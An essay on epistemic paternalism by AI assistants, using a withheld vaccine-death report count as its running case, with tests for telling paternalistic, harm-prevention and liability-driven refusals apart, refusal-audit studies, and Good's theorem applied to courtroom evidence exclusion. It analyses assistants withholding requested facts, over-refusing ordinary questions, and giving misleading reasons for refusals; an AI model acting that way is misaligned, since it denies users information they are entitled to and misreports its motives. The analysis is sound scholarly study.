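# When epistemic paternalism by AI assistants is justified

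## What epistemic paternalism is and which acts of an AI assistant count

Epistemic paternalism is interfering with a person's inquiry, without consulting them, to improve what they believe or understand. Ordinary paternalism restricts what people do for their own good, as a seat belt law does. Epistemic paternalism influences what information they see and how they weigh it. Judges practise it when they withhold a defendant's criminal record from a jury that would give it too much weight. Philosophers have debated since 1991 when such interference is justified, and the debate now includes AI assistants, which answer questions by writing a few paragraphs from a very large body of material and leaving out the rest.

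Suppose that a user asks an assistant how many reports of deaths after a particular vaccination the health authorities have received. The figure is public and accurate as a count of reports, but it includes deaths from any cause that followed an injection. If ten million people get the vaccine, and one in a hundred people in that group dies in an ordinary year, about 1,900 of them will die within a week of the injection even if the vaccine has no effect. People often misread the count of reports as a count of deaths the vaccine caused, so the developer has trained the assistant to omit it. The assistant instead describes the safety studies and correctly states that the vaccine is very safe. Every sentence in the reply is true, and a user who might have formed a false belief has formed a true one, but the reply doesn't answer the user's question.

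The philosopher Alvin Goldman began the debate with a 1991 paper, which starts from a norm that the assistant in this case breaks. The norm applies when one person is about to make up their mind on a question and another controls evidence bearing on it. From a purely epistemic point of view, the second person should make available all the relevant evidence they can easily supply. This extends to communicators a principle that most philosophers accept for a person thinking alone, who should reason from their total evidence (everything they have to go on) and not from a selected part of it. The assistant can easily supply one number. The number is also relevant, both because the user asked for it and because a count far above the expected number of deaths would be a warning sign about the vaccine.

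Goldman claimed that the norm has exceptions. Jackson's *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?* gives a later restatement of the claim, in which a communicator sometimes need not share all the relevant evidence, if withholding some makes the hearer more likely to believe the truth. Goldman's leading case was the American rules of evidence, which in his view protect jurors from their own "folly", a remark that Pritchard (2013) quotes at length in *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value*. Goldman claimed only that some exceptions exist, not that withholding evidence is right whenever it would help. The claim is also made "from a purely epistemic point of view", so it doesn't answer moral objections.

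### The three defining conditions

In *Epistemic Paternalism*, Ahlstrom-Vij (2013) defends the practice on the grounds that people overrate their own reasoning, so each of us sees why others should accept intellectual advice and reasoning aids but not why we should. Most later writers start from his definition, on which an act is epistemically paternalistic when it meets three conditions: interference, non-consultation and improvement.

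An act meets the interference condition if it limits a person's freedom to conduct their inquiry as they see fit. Croce, in *Epistemic Paternalism and the Service Conception of Epistemic Authority*, points out that such acts can limit different parts of an inquiry. A judge who excludes evidence limits the jury's access to information, while a health department that makes clinicians use a statistical prediction model limits how they collect it. The user in the vaccine case had chosen to inquire by getting the figure and judging it for themselves, and the omission prevents them from doing so within that conversation.

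On Croce's reading, the non-consultation condition depends on whether the interferer asked the person, not on whether the person would have objected. An assistant that withholds the number without asking therefore meets the condition even if the user would have been grateful. *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism* (Joly Chock and Matheson 2020) gives the example of the school curriculum, which adults settle without seeking the pupils' approval. Jackson objects that someone might consult you, hear you refuse, and go ahead anyway, which is surely paternalism too, so she would replace consultation with consent. But Croce's condition already covers her case, because he also counts an interferer who knows what the person wants and disregards it. On that reading, the condition also covers an assistant that repeats its earlier reply after the user writes "give me the raw number,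 I know it does not show cause".

AI assistants easily meet the condition that users aren't consulted, because few products make the effort to consult them. Clark, Shen and colleagues (2025) observed in *Epistemic Alignment* that people who wanted a model to cite reputable sources or show several perspectives had no structured way to tell it so, and shared prompts whose effects nobody had measured. Such a user has never had a proper chance to say whether they want alarming figures left out.

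The improvement condition requires the interferer to act with the aim of making the person epistemically better off. An interference that backfires is still paternalistic, though probably a bad one. This condition excludes much ordinary withholding. A model that declines to repeat a customer's credit-card number, one of the harmless examples of "secretive AI" in Communications of the ACM, does so to protect the customer's money rather than to improve anyone's beliefs.

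Purposes are often mixed, however, and philosophers disagree about how to classify such cases. In *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, Bullock allows the purpose to be epistemic "exclusively or not", so an interferer may have other reasons as well. Jackson argues that requiring a purely epistemic motive would exclude nearly all real cases, even the judge's, since judges mostly care about convicting the guilty and freeing the innocent. But if any mix of motives counts, she finds it hard to say what separates epistemic paternalism from the ordinary kind. For her own discussion, she assumes that an act with a mainly non-epistemic motive does not count. Bullock's wording is more useful for AI assistants. A developer that withholds the vaccine count will almost always also care about vaccination rates and its own reputation, so a definition that ruled out second motives would exclude nearly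 every developer. The user's beliefs must still be among the developer's actual reasons.

These conditions define epistemic paternalism but do not determine whether it is right or wrong. In the edited collection *Epistemic Paternalism*, Bernal and Axtell (2020) warn against confusing the practice with its justification. The warning is needed because many philosophers use the phrase for the thesis that such interference is sometimes justified. Ahlstrom-Vij keeps his tests of justification, the alignment and burden-of-proof conditions, separate from his definition. Calling the vaccine omission paternalistic therefore leaves open whether it is justified.

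### Better off by what standard

Goldman measured improvement by veritism, the view that the basic epistemic good is having true beliefs and avoiding false ones. On this view, everything else epistemologists value, such as good justification or a reliable method, is a means to that end. The vaccine omission leaves the user without a true belief about the size of the count but prevents the false belief that the vaccine killed that many people. The false belief would have mattered much more, so a veritist can call the omission an improvement, provided this user would have misread the number.

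Pritchard thinks defenders of epistemic paternalism should consider understanding as well as true belief. He argues that understanding is always an achievement, meaning a success that someone owes to their own ability and that took real skill or overcame a real obstacle. Achievements are part of a good life in a way that lucky successes are not, so understanding has a value that a count of true beliefs leaves out. Much knowledge requires no such achievement. A child can know that the house burned down because of faulty wiring just because a parent told him, but he doesn't understand why it burned down until he has some grasp of how wiring can start a fire. Croce adds intellectual virtues, the settled habits of a good inquirer, to what paternalism can aim for, and gives the example of a teacher who withholds the tools for solving a geometry problem so that the student will develop analytical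 skill.

The choice of standard matters in the vaccine case. A user who learns only that the vaccine is safe is much like the child who has heard about the wiring. To understand how a safe vaccine can have a large number of reported deaths, they need to see such a number next to the number of deaths that would have happened anyway. Omitting the figure keeps them from wrongly concluding that the vaccine is dangerous, but it also removes an opportunity to learn why that conclusion is wrong. If they come across the figure elsewhere, as they may well, they will be no better prepared to interpret it.

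### Interference without withholding

The vaccine omission withholds evidence to promote true belief, and Goldman framed the whole subject in those terms. Jackson finds both parts of this frame, withholding evidence and promoting true belief, too narrow. The second assumes veritism, which many epistemologists reject, and a definition shouldn't settle that dispute. Someone might also interfere to give another person better justified beliefs, or to turn a lucky true belief into knowledge. Jackson therefore replaces the aim of promoting true belief with "for their own epistemic good".

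She objects to "withholding" because people also steer one another's inquiries in other ways. They can supply unwanted information, as when a doctor tells a patient a diagnosis that the patient did not want to know. They can influence how a person weighs evidence. A philosophy teacher who sets out two theories, dwells on the virtue of simplicity and never mentions explanatory power makes students much more likely to accept the simpler theory, without hiding any fact about either. They can also choose the order in which they present information. Jackson cites research suggesting that patients make better treatment choices when the most important information comes first. She adds deception and coercion to the list, following Bullock. For example, teachers deceive students slightly when they present Newton's mechanics as the complete account of motion to make quantum mechanics easier to learn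 later.

An assistant could answer the vaccine question in several of these ways. It could state the count in the last line, after four paragraphs on clinical trials. It could state the count at once and then dwell on the weaknesses of voluntary reports, without mentioning that they help detect rare side effects. It could falsely reply that no such count exists. A definition that covers only withholding would miss the first two, and an assistant has to choose an order and emphasis in every answer.

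That last point shows that a wide definition risks counting everything as paternalism. Jackson tests hers on an author who writes a book on the philosophy of mind to improve its readers. A student finds the book in a library and changes her mind. The author has improved her inquiry, and she never agreed to the book being written, yet nobody would call the author a paternalist. This is partly because the student chose to pick the book up. Jackson also tightens the definition by requiring the interference to be intentional and significant, though she admits that "significant" is imprecise. Her cases range from a neighbour who tells you about his day whether you want it or not, through a selective presentation of arguments, to lying and brainwashing.

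Both additions help with assistants. If a reply lacks the count only because the training data did not contain it, nobody intended the gap, and the reply is merely incomplete. And if the assistant gives the count together with an account of how much it proves, the unrequested explanation belongs near the talkative neighbour. Informing of this sort adds to what the user has to go on and takes nothing away, so it will seldom be a significant interference. (Shane Ryan denies that paternalism requires any interference with liberty, a dispute that matters more for ranking changes such as Facebook's Click-Gap.)

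### Summarising and interfering

Every summary leaves something out, usually for the reader's benefit. Joshi (2025), in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, does not count this as interference, but he gives an example of an omission that does count. In it, a technical literature that the public cannot realistically read supports two broad claims, A and B. The researchers want the public to reach a certain true conclusion and expect that A alone will get people there, so they publish A and keep quiet about B. This is interference of the same sort as the judge's. Joshi suggests, as a first attempt, that to avoid it the researchers must offer a representative summary of the evidence, one from which the audience can make up their own minds on whatever range of questions they care about. The researchers need not mention B every time, but B must remain sufficiently accessible.

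Under this test, much depends on what the user asked. If the user had asked only whether the vaccine is safe, an answer based on trials and follow-up studies could have left out the raw count and still been representative, as long as the assistant would give the number to anyone who asked for it. But this user asked for the count, so brevity can't explain why the assistant left it out.

Filtering out noise is easier to defend. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes assistants that could act as "attention guardians" by screening out clickbait and irrelevant advertisements. Removing material that is irrelevant to what the user wants to know doesn't hinder their inquiry. Filtering becomes a problem when "noise" includes relevant facts that people tend to misread.

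An assistant can also leave a fact available but hard to find, which falls between a full answer and an omission. Joshi leaves open what to say about a similar case, a report that states B in footnote 38. With an assistant, the count might appear in a table at the far end of a linked document, only if the user asks a second time, or on a government website that the reply never mentions. One could argue that the user remains free to find the count in all of these cases, and that a public statistic is by its nature accessible. This argument has some force, because a judge's ruling blocks almost every lawful way for a juror to learn of an old conviction, whereas an assistant blocks one way among many.

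A user could look elsewhere for a figure that an assistant leaves out, but has no cue to do so if the reply doesn't indicate that the figure is missing. A page of search results shows its reader that there are several sources and that they may differ. By contrast, *Position* (2026) describes an assistant as searching, filtering, combining and explaining in a single fluent reply, so that the work of judging sources passes from the user to the system.

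A workable reading of "sufficiently accessible", then, is that someone who does not already know the fact could reach it by a step they would think of taking. A reply that says "there is also a raw count of reports, which does not show how many deaths the vaccine caused; ask if you want it" meets this standard even though the user must ask for the number, but a link labelled "further reading", with the count on page 60, does not. An assistant that gives the number only on a second request is harder to classify. Some people repeat a question when the first reply misses the point, and they would get the number easily, but others will assume the first reply was complete. The developer's purpose may have to decide such cases. If the developer required a second request because it expected most users not to make one, the requirement serves the same purpose as leaving the number out.

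### Who is interfering

The conditions refer to an interferer with a purpose, but saying "the assistant left it out" does not identify the interferer. It could be the model, the business that deploys it in a product, or the developer that trained it.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the company's public rules for how its models should behave. When instructions conflict, the models follow OpenAI's first, then those of businesses that build on its models, then those of users. The first version of the rules included an example in which a business uses the assistant as a maths tutor for a ninth-grade algebra student and instructs it to hold something back from the student. Here the business interferes, for much the same reason as Croce's geometry teacher. Likewise, if a pharmacy chain told its assistant never to mention raw counts of reported deaths, because customers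 misread them, the pharmacy would be the paternalist. The company that trained the model would share responsibility for permitting this.

When no such instruction exists and the omission comes from training, the developer is the natural candidate. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a long "constitution" for them in January 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that in training the model uses these principles to criticise and revise its own responses. A single sentence in such a document can therefore affect what a great many users read. According to The Decoder, the constitution calls for real information in place of caution that comes from fear of liability or from "a worry that it will overwhelm us". The second motive is clearly paternalistic, so the document leans against paternalism.

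It is hard to say whether a model could have purposes of its own in the sense the improvement condition requires, but most cases don't depend on the answer. OpenAI's 2026 account treats benefiting humanity as the company's aim, not as a goal for the model to pursue on its own. If a model withheld the vaccine count because it judged for itself that this was good for the user, it would be departing from its developer's rules, and the developer would be accountable.

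Omissions that nobody decided on are an awkward case. Suppose the people who rated answers during training tended to prefer reassuring ones, and this left the model with a general tendency to omit alarming figures. No one intended the omission, so it is not paternalism on Jackson's tightened definition. It becomes paternalism once someone at the developer notices the tendency and keeps it for the users' sake, even though the user would see the same reply before and after that decision.

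## Telling paternalism apart from harm prevention and liability avoidance in AI refusals

When an assistant replies "I can't help with that", the user can't tell why it refused. The developer may want to keep the user from forming a false belief or hurting themselves, to protect other people, or to avoid a lawsuit or bad publicity. Under the improvement condition, a refusal is epistemically paternalistic only if it is motivated by concern for the user's beliefs or understanding. Refusing for the user's safety is ordinary paternalism, and refusing to protect other people or the company isn't paternalism.

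### Three counterfactual tests

One way to identify a motive is to imagine a single circumstance changed and ask whether the developer would still want the refusal.

- The interpretation test: would the refusal remain if the user were certain to interpret the answer correctly?
- The harm test: would it remain if the answer could harm nobody except the user?
- The exposure test: would it remain if nobody could sue or embarrass the developer over the answer?

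If a refusal would disappear under one of these changes, the corresponding worry was necessary for it. But a worry can matter even if the refusal would remain without it, because a developer can have two reasons that are each enough. A company that fears both a chemical attack and the lawsuits after it would still refuse if either danger vanished, so testing one change at a time would wrongly suggest that neither mattered. Changing two circumstances together and leaving the third alone helps avoid this mistake. If the assistant would still refuse when nobody else could be harmed and nobody could sue, then some concern for the user is enough to explain the refusal.

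Changing two circumstances also identifies a developer that cares about misreading only because of what the user does next. Suppose an assistant refuses to give a figure about a company's products because a user might misread it and post the misreading online, and the company might then sue the developer. The assistant would give the figure to a user certain to read it correctly, which makes the refusal look like epistemic paternalism. But it would also give the figure if the company couldn't sue, even to a user just as likely to misread it, so the refusal is meant to avoid liability rather than to protect the user from a false belief.

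The tests assume that the assistant has an accurate answer to give, because there is no motive to identify when a model can't answer. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) divides refusals into those where a model cannot do what the user asks and those where it should not.

### Four refusals

Refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent is harm prevention, because the refusal would lose most of its point only if the product couldn't harm anyone but the user. Helping the user understand the answer would make them more dangerous, and the developer would presumably refuse even if it were immune from lawsuits. But the topic of chemistry alone doesn't determine whether a refusal prevents harm. Someone who asks which cleaning products give off toxic gas when mixed, and interprets the answer correctly, is safer for having it. A developer that refuses this question has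 either misjudged the danger or is thinking about how the answer would look in a news story.

A refusal is harder to classify when a user who takes a blood thinner asks whether they can also take ibuprofen. The developer may fear that the user will treat a general statement about the two drugs as clearance for their own case. A refusal for that reason is at least partly epistemic, because the assistant would answer someone who was certain to interpret the answer correctly, but the false belief matters mainly because it could lead to bleeding. Bullock's wording allows mixed purposes, so it would count the refusal as epistemic paternalism, while Jackson's working assumption would exclude it if health is the main concern. The harm test makes no difference because only the user is at risk. The exposure test may well make a difference, since an injured user can sue.

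Rules on medical and legal advice can combine all of these motives. For example, a rule might forbid an assistant to give individual advice unless a licensed professional takes part. This protects patients from bad treatment and clients from bad legal decisions, and it also protects the developer from the charge of practising without a licence. Whether the rule is epistemically paternalistic depends on how much the assistant may still explain. An assistant that declines to say what this user should take can still give the relevant facts, such as that taking ibuprofen with blood thinners raises the risk of bleeding. It withholds those facts if it only replies "ask your doctor".

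Models seem to refuse this kind of question much less consistently than requests for help with crimes. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 16 models 200 prompts that a safety classifier had labelled unsafe. The models failed to comply with 95% of the prompts about violent crime but only 47% of those under "Specialized Advice", the category closest to medical and legal questions.

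A refusal is most likely to be epistemically paternalistic when the user has asked for the case for a conspiracy theory. Suppose the user wants the best argument that the trails behind aircraft are harmful chemicals sprayed by a secret government group. A list of suggestive details can mislead people who don't know the counterarguments. If the user were certain to weigh the list properly, refusing would have little point, and the user could use it to prepare for an argument with a relative. With other theories, preventing harm to others matters more. The "Great Replacement" theory, which alleges that other groups are replacing white populations, could encourage violence against the people it blames, and a developer could refuse to argue for it without considering the user's beliefs.

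In the last case, an earlier version of an assistant falsely stated that a mayor had been to prison, the mayor threatened to sue, and the assistant now stops whenever a user types his name. It stops even for users who know that models invent things, so the interpretation test rules out an epistemic motive. The harm test is less decisive, because the mayor is himself a third party whom a false criminal record could ruin. The scope of the refusal helps separate harm prevention from liability avoidance. Refusing questions about his alleged crimes would protect him, but also refusing questions about his parking policy protects him very little and makes more sense as a crude way to ensure that the model never produces another sentence he could sue over. Another sign of liability avoidance would be that the assistant still discusses other mayors who haven't threatened to sue, since it is presumably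 just as likely to invent convictions for them.

Developers have some reason to worry about such threats. In *Silenced by Design*, El Touny (2026) notes that American law shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, but an assistant writes its own sentences and may not get the same protection. She argues that companies may therefore refuse controversial topics in advance, because a refusal costs them less than a lawsuit. She started from a single incident in which Microsoft's Copilot declined to summarise published material on the use of AI in the Gaza war, citing "blocked content". Other assistants summarised it when she asked, which makes it less likely that the summaries were dangerous but doesn't show what Microsoft was worried about.

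### What stated reasons, timing and patterns reveal

Outsiders can't apply the three tests to a developer's intentions, but they can sometimes apply a similar test to its product. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked models to reproduce Wikipedia text on 421 topics. In the first round GPT-4.1 refused 166 times, and 103 of those refusals gave the length of the text as a reason. The researchers later shortened such texts and asked again. Some requests succeeded, but in other cases the models still refused on grounds of length, although they had reproduced longer texts on other subjects. The models also cited copyright, which makes little sense for Wikipedia, whose licence allows copying with attribution. This is close to a counterfactual test, and it shows that length did not explain the refusals that persisted,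 though it doesn't reveal the actual reason.

That result is a reason for caution about studies that classify refusals by the reasons models give. Li and colleagues used another model to sort the refusals, after checking its labels against human ones. They found that 70% appealed to ethics, a category that includes harm and illegality, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the company's rules and 1% claimed inability. The 6% does not measure how often companies refuse in their own interest, because an assistant can learn to express moral disapproval of a request that its developer's lawyers wanted blocked.

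These classifications also can't show how common epistemic paternalism is. None of the four categories fits a reply such as "people tend to misread this figure". Von Recum and colleagues use 16 finer categories, but the condensed version in El Touny's essay, which includes legal compliance, privacy and hazardous information, has no category for misreading. Li and colleagues also selected only harmful prompts, so their sample would have excluded a true but easily misread statistic like the vaccine count.

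Changes over time in what a model refuses can reveal more about the motive than stated reasons do. Dai and colleagues found that GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion in early September 2025, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill that lets people sue anyone who distributes abortion pills by mail. Readers' ability to interpret encyclopedia articles did not change that month, so the timing suggests the motive was not epistemic. But an unrelated update to the model could also have caused the refusals. The evidence for liability avoidance would be stronger if refusals began after a legal threat and stopped once the threat had gone.

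A developer's location is also a clue to why its model refuses. In the same monitoring, the Chinese model DeepSeek refused about 31% of requests on topics that are sensitive in China, against 0.4% for GPT-5. Chinese law requires generated content to reflect "core socialist values", which gives DeepSeek's developer an obvious legal motive. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models about political figures in six languages and concluded that refusals and omissions mostly depend on the provider's domestic audience. If developers were mainly protecting users from misreading, we would expect refusals to depend on how confusing the material is, not where the company is based. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) provides weaker evidence of commercial motives. It studied one unnamed model,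 whose refusals were most noticeable where its provider had products to sell.

In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2026) systematically audited how seven chatbots responded to conspiracy theories. Between October and December 2024, they posed as a casually curious user and asked scripted questions, with 5 to 15 questions per theory. They covered five old, thoroughly debunked theories, including chemtrails and the claim that 9/11 was an inside job, and four that were in the news at the time, such as the claim that Democrats had created Hurricane Milton. The chatbots countered the theory with facts in 73% of replies to neutral questions and 78% of replies to leading ones. Not all of them did this well, and one version of Grok, in its "Fun Mode", directed users to websites that promote 9/11 theories.

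Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash was the only chatbot in the audit that often declined to respond. It gave stock replies to 36 questions, mostly on politics, typically saying that it could make mistakes and suggesting Google Search. If the risk of mistakes was the real reason, these refusals reflect a limit on what the model can do. They don't look like an attempt to protect users from misleading material, because a search engine will return the same theories without helping users evaluate them. Avoiding embarrassment over elections is a more plausible motive, but the audit can't confirm this from the replies alone.

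FitzGerald and colleagues also found that the chatbots expressed disapproval most often when a theory was racist, and were much more permissive with theories about President Kennedy's assassination. They suggest, "more cynically, and perhaps more realistically", that strictness about race protects the companies' finances. That may be right, but racist theories also endanger people, so a developer that cared only about preventing violence would produce much the same pattern. Companies have since released newer versions of several of these chatbots, so the results may no longer hold.

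### From refusals to partial answers

A published policy is better evidence of motive than a model's explanation of itself, because the developer has to train and test models against the policy. In August 2025 OpenAI described a change in how it trains models to handle dangerous requests. Earlier models learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on the intent a request implied. This worked badly. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows that OpenAI's o3 model answered a technical question in full when the wording was neutral, but refused to give exactly the same information when the wording was slightly more suspicious.

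The new method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, focuses on what the answer contains. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a "safe-completion" that stays general and leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that briefly gives a reason and suggests alternatives. During training, each response to a safety-related prompt receives a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is h × s. A detailed but clearly dangerous answer scores 0 for safety, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. A flat refusal might score 1 for safety but only 0.1 for helpfulness, which gives a reward of 0.1. A general overview that scores 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness gets 0.6, so training rewards the model for saying as much as the policy allows.

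OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour. The criterion used to be whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing, and is now whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harmful action, so a broad overview of how car thieves work is acceptable. The new criterion is nearly the same as the harm test and does not depend on whether the user would misinterpret the answer, which is good evidence that refusals under this policy are harm prevention. The helpfulness score, however, leaves some room for paternalism because it includes support for the user's "underlying well-being".

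Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 with o3 on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often, by 9 percentage points on requests that could be innocent or harmful and by 10 on malicious ones. The two models differ in many other ways, so a separate experiment on two models that differed only in safety training is better evidence of the training's effect. Outside reviewers judged those two models about equally safe, scoring the one trained with the new method 0.90 and the other 0.87. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old model's in 30%, with the rest tied. OpenAI ran the study, but the reviewers did not see its policy. Later work such as *ALTSTEER* (2026) also tries to add explanations and alternatives to refusals, without changing which requests the model refuses.

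Partial answers let an assistant withhold less, but they can also make withholding harder to notice. In the example from Yuan and colleagues, GPT-5's answer states which details it won't give and why, and directs the user to people who can supply them. A general answer that never mentioned the missing details would look complete. Dai and colleagues left such silent failures out of their refusal rates, so GPT-5's rate of 1.2%, against 3.9% for GPT-4.1, doesn't show that it withholds less.

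### Whether the motive matters to the user

A user who gets no answer could object that these distinctions matter only to philosophers, because the question goes unanswered whatever the developer's reason. User behaviour may support this objection. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared what users did after the same model refused or answered nearly identical prompts. For about half of the models he could measure precisely, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. However, he treated all refusals as one kind of event, so his results don't show whether the reason for a refusal changes how users react.

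The objection is right about what the user loses, but the motive determines what the developer has to show. If it refuses in order to protect the user's beliefs, it has to show that this user would probably misread the answer, and that withholding it works better than explaining it. If it refuses in order to protect other people, it has to show that the answer would endanger them. The user's competence is then irrelevant, so a chemist can't obtain the nerve agent procedure by proving that they understand it. If the developer is protecting itself, it has to show that the legal risk is real and that a narrower refusal would not be enough, and it can't claim to be acting for the user's benefit. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) treats unjustified paternalism, deception and exploitation as separate moral failures of AI systems. A company that blocks the mayor's name to avoid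 a lawsuit but tells users that it is for their own good is deceiving them, in addition to any wrong in the refusal itself.

The motive for a refusal also affects how the user can answer it. Someone who asks for the vaccine count and explains why it doesn't show causation has answered the worry that they will misread it. If the assistant still refuses, the developer needs another reason that applies to this figure. A developer with several motives may rely on any one that is sufficient, but it can't use the danger of nerve agents to defend withholding a public statistic.

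## Excluding evidence in court: how withholding a fact can improve a judgment

A developer that withholds the vaccine count to protect users' beliefs assumes that those users will judge better with less information. Judges make the same assumption about jurors when they exclude evidence that jurors might misuse. This assumption needs defending, because a theorem shows that an ideal reasoner never expects to do worse by looking at evidence that is free to obtain.

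### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good published his proof of the theorem in a three-page note in 1967. He was responding to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer about a bet on a horse called Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given everything you know about the race. On the theory Ayer was criticising, both probabilities correctly measure how far some body of evidence supports a win, so it is unclear why you should base your bet on the second. Good answered that choices based on more evidence have at least as high an expected value as choices based on less. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces earlier versions of this answer to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1954 book by Leonard Savage and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

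One of Hosiasson's examples, with some invented numbers, shows how the theorem works. A photographer is deciding whether to travel to a country town on Sunday to take pictures, which he can do only in fine weather. If he goes, he gains $100 in fine weather and loses $60 in rain, and the two are equally likely. Going has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = $20. Staying home is worth $0, so he should go.

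Suppose he can first look at a free forecast that is right 80% of the time. If it predicts fine weather, going is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 60 = $68. If it predicts rain, going is worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 60 = −$28, so he stays at home. Each prediction comes up half the time, so looking first raises his expected gain from $20 to $34. A poor forecast, right only 55% of the time, would neither raise nor lower his expected gain, because going would still be worth $12 after a prediction of rain and he would go either way.

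In general, let P(Hᵢ) be the probability of each possible state of the world, uᵢⱼ the value of act j in state i, and Eₖ the possible results of looking. The theorem compares two quantities:

- Choosing without looking: maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ)uᵢⱼ
- Looking and then choosing: Σₖ P(Eₖ) maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ | Eₖ)uᵢⱼ

Someone who looks at the evidence before acting can expect to do at least as well as someone who doesn't. They can choose a different act for each result, but they can also choose the same act every time, which is all that someone who doesn't look can do.

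The proof assumes that the reasoner gives the evidence its correct weight. If the photographer mistakes the poor forecast for the good one, he will stay at home whenever it predicts rain, even though going would still be worthwhile. His expected gain is then 0.5 × (0.55 × 100 − 0.45 × 60) = $14. He would expect $20 if he never saw the forecast, so a friend who hid it from him would leave him better off on average.

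The theorem also assumes that looking takes no money or effort and doesn't affect what the available acts would achieve. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim. For example, a seller who learns that you have had a painting valued may raise the price. The second assumption matters in court because admitting evidence can change how the police and defendants behave.

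The theorem is also limited because it uses the reasoner's own probabilities. If you knew that Sunday would be fine, you might want to hide a forecast of rain even from a photographer who would give it the right weight. (You could also just tell him that it will be fine, an option that matters for reliable AI advisers.) But a trial judge doesn't claim to know whether the defendant is guilty, so if the judge excludes free evidence purely to make the verdict more accurate, it must be because the jurors would misuse it.

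### When jurors give a conviction too much weight

Suppose a man with an earlier conviction for burglary is on trial for burglary again, and the other evidence makes it 20% likely that he is guilty, which is odds of 1 to 4. How much the conviction should raise the odds depends on how much more common such convictions are among guilty defendants than innocent ones. If 60% of guilty defendants and 30% of innocent defendants have one, the conviction doubles the odds to 2 to 4, or a 33% chance that he is guilty.

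The figure for innocent people could be as high as 30% because the police may look for suspects among people they have arrested before. A juror who overlooks this might compare the defendant with the general public. If only 6% of the public have such a conviction, the juror will multiply the odds of guilt by ten rather than two and conclude that the man is 71% likely to be guilty.

If the judge withholds the conviction, the jurors remain at 20%, which is 13 percentage points too low, whereas they end up 38 points too high if the judge admits it. Withholding it therefore leaves them closer to the correct figure. The two errors would be equal if the jurors multiplied the odds by 3.5 on hearing of the conviction, which would take them to 47%. If they multiplied by three, they would still overrate the conviction but judge better with it than without it. Justifying exclusion on grounds of accuracy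 therefore requires showing that jurors exaggerate enough to judge worse with the conviction than without it.

The break-even point also depends on the rest of the case. If the conviction truly doubles the odds of guilt, admitting it and excluding it produce equal errors when jurors multiply the odds by 3 + 2o, where o is the odds from the other evidence. When the other evidence puts guilt at 80%, o is 4 and the break-even multiplier is 11. The multiplier is higher in a strong case because the jurors' estimate is already near 100% and has little room to overshoot.

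However, a jury has to deliver a verdict, not a percentage. The law sets no number for proof beyond reasonable doubt, but the figures below assume that jurors convict when they think guilt is at least 95% likely. They also assume that the earlier conviction should double the odds of guilt, but that jurors multiply them by ten.

| Jurors' estimate without the conviction | Correct estimate with it | Jurors' estimate with it |
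|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 71% |
| 80% | 89% | 98% |
| 92% | 96% | 99% |

In the weakest case, the jury acquits whether or not the judge admits the prior conviction. In the middle case, admitting and withholding it both produce an error of about 9 points, but only admitting it leads to a guilty verdict that the evidence doesn't support. In the strongest case, withholding it leads the jury to acquit someone whom a perfect reasoner would convict. Whether a policy of exclusion is worthwhile therefore depends on how often each kind of case occurs and how much worse it is to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one.

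It also depends on how much real jurors exaggerate, which is hard to measure. A researcher could give two groups of mock jurors the same case, tell only one group about the earlier conviction, and compare how often each group votes to convict. But careful jurors would also convict more often after hearing about it, because it is some evidence of guilt. A difference between the groups shows misuse only if it is larger than the earlier conviction justifies. To work out how large a difference is justified, the researcher would need real figures in place of the invented 60% and 30%, and courts have no independent way of finding out which defendants are innocent.

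The same experiment could test a judge's instruction to disregard evidence by adding a third group of jurors, who hear about the conviction and are then told to disregard it. If these jurors convict more often than jurors who never heard about it, the instruction hasn't fully worked. Researchers can make this comparison without knowing how much weight the conviction deserves, because jurors who obey the instruction should give it none.

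Jurors can also misuse a past conviction without misjudging any probability. A juror might correctly put the chance of guilt at 33% and still vote to convict, because wrongly imprisoning a known burglar seems less terrible than wrongly imprisoning someone with a clean record. Better statistics wouldn't prevent this. A judge who excludes the conviction for this reason protects the defendant from unfair treatment but doesn't improve the jurors' beliefs, so the exclusion doesn't meet the improvement condition for epistemic paternalism.

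### The American rules

The Federal Rules of Evidence, which govern trials in US federal courts, cover both kinds of misuse. Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice, confusion or misleading the jury substantially outweigh its probative value (how much it helps to prove something). The word "substantially" favours admission, because a judge who thinks the harm only slightly exceeds the value should let the jury hear the evidence.

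Rule 404(b) excludes a type of inference instead of leaving each case to the judge's estimate. Prosecutors can't use a defendant's other crimes to show that he has a bad character and therefore probably committed this crime too. They may use those crimes for other purposes, such as proving motive, intent or identity. If the burglar in the example had once disabled an alarm with an unusual home-made tool, and someone used the same kind of tool in this burglary, the earlier one could help to identify him. But if the earlier burglary is relevant only because people who have burgled before are more likely to do it again, Rule 404(b) excludes it, even though that inference doubled the odds in the calculation.

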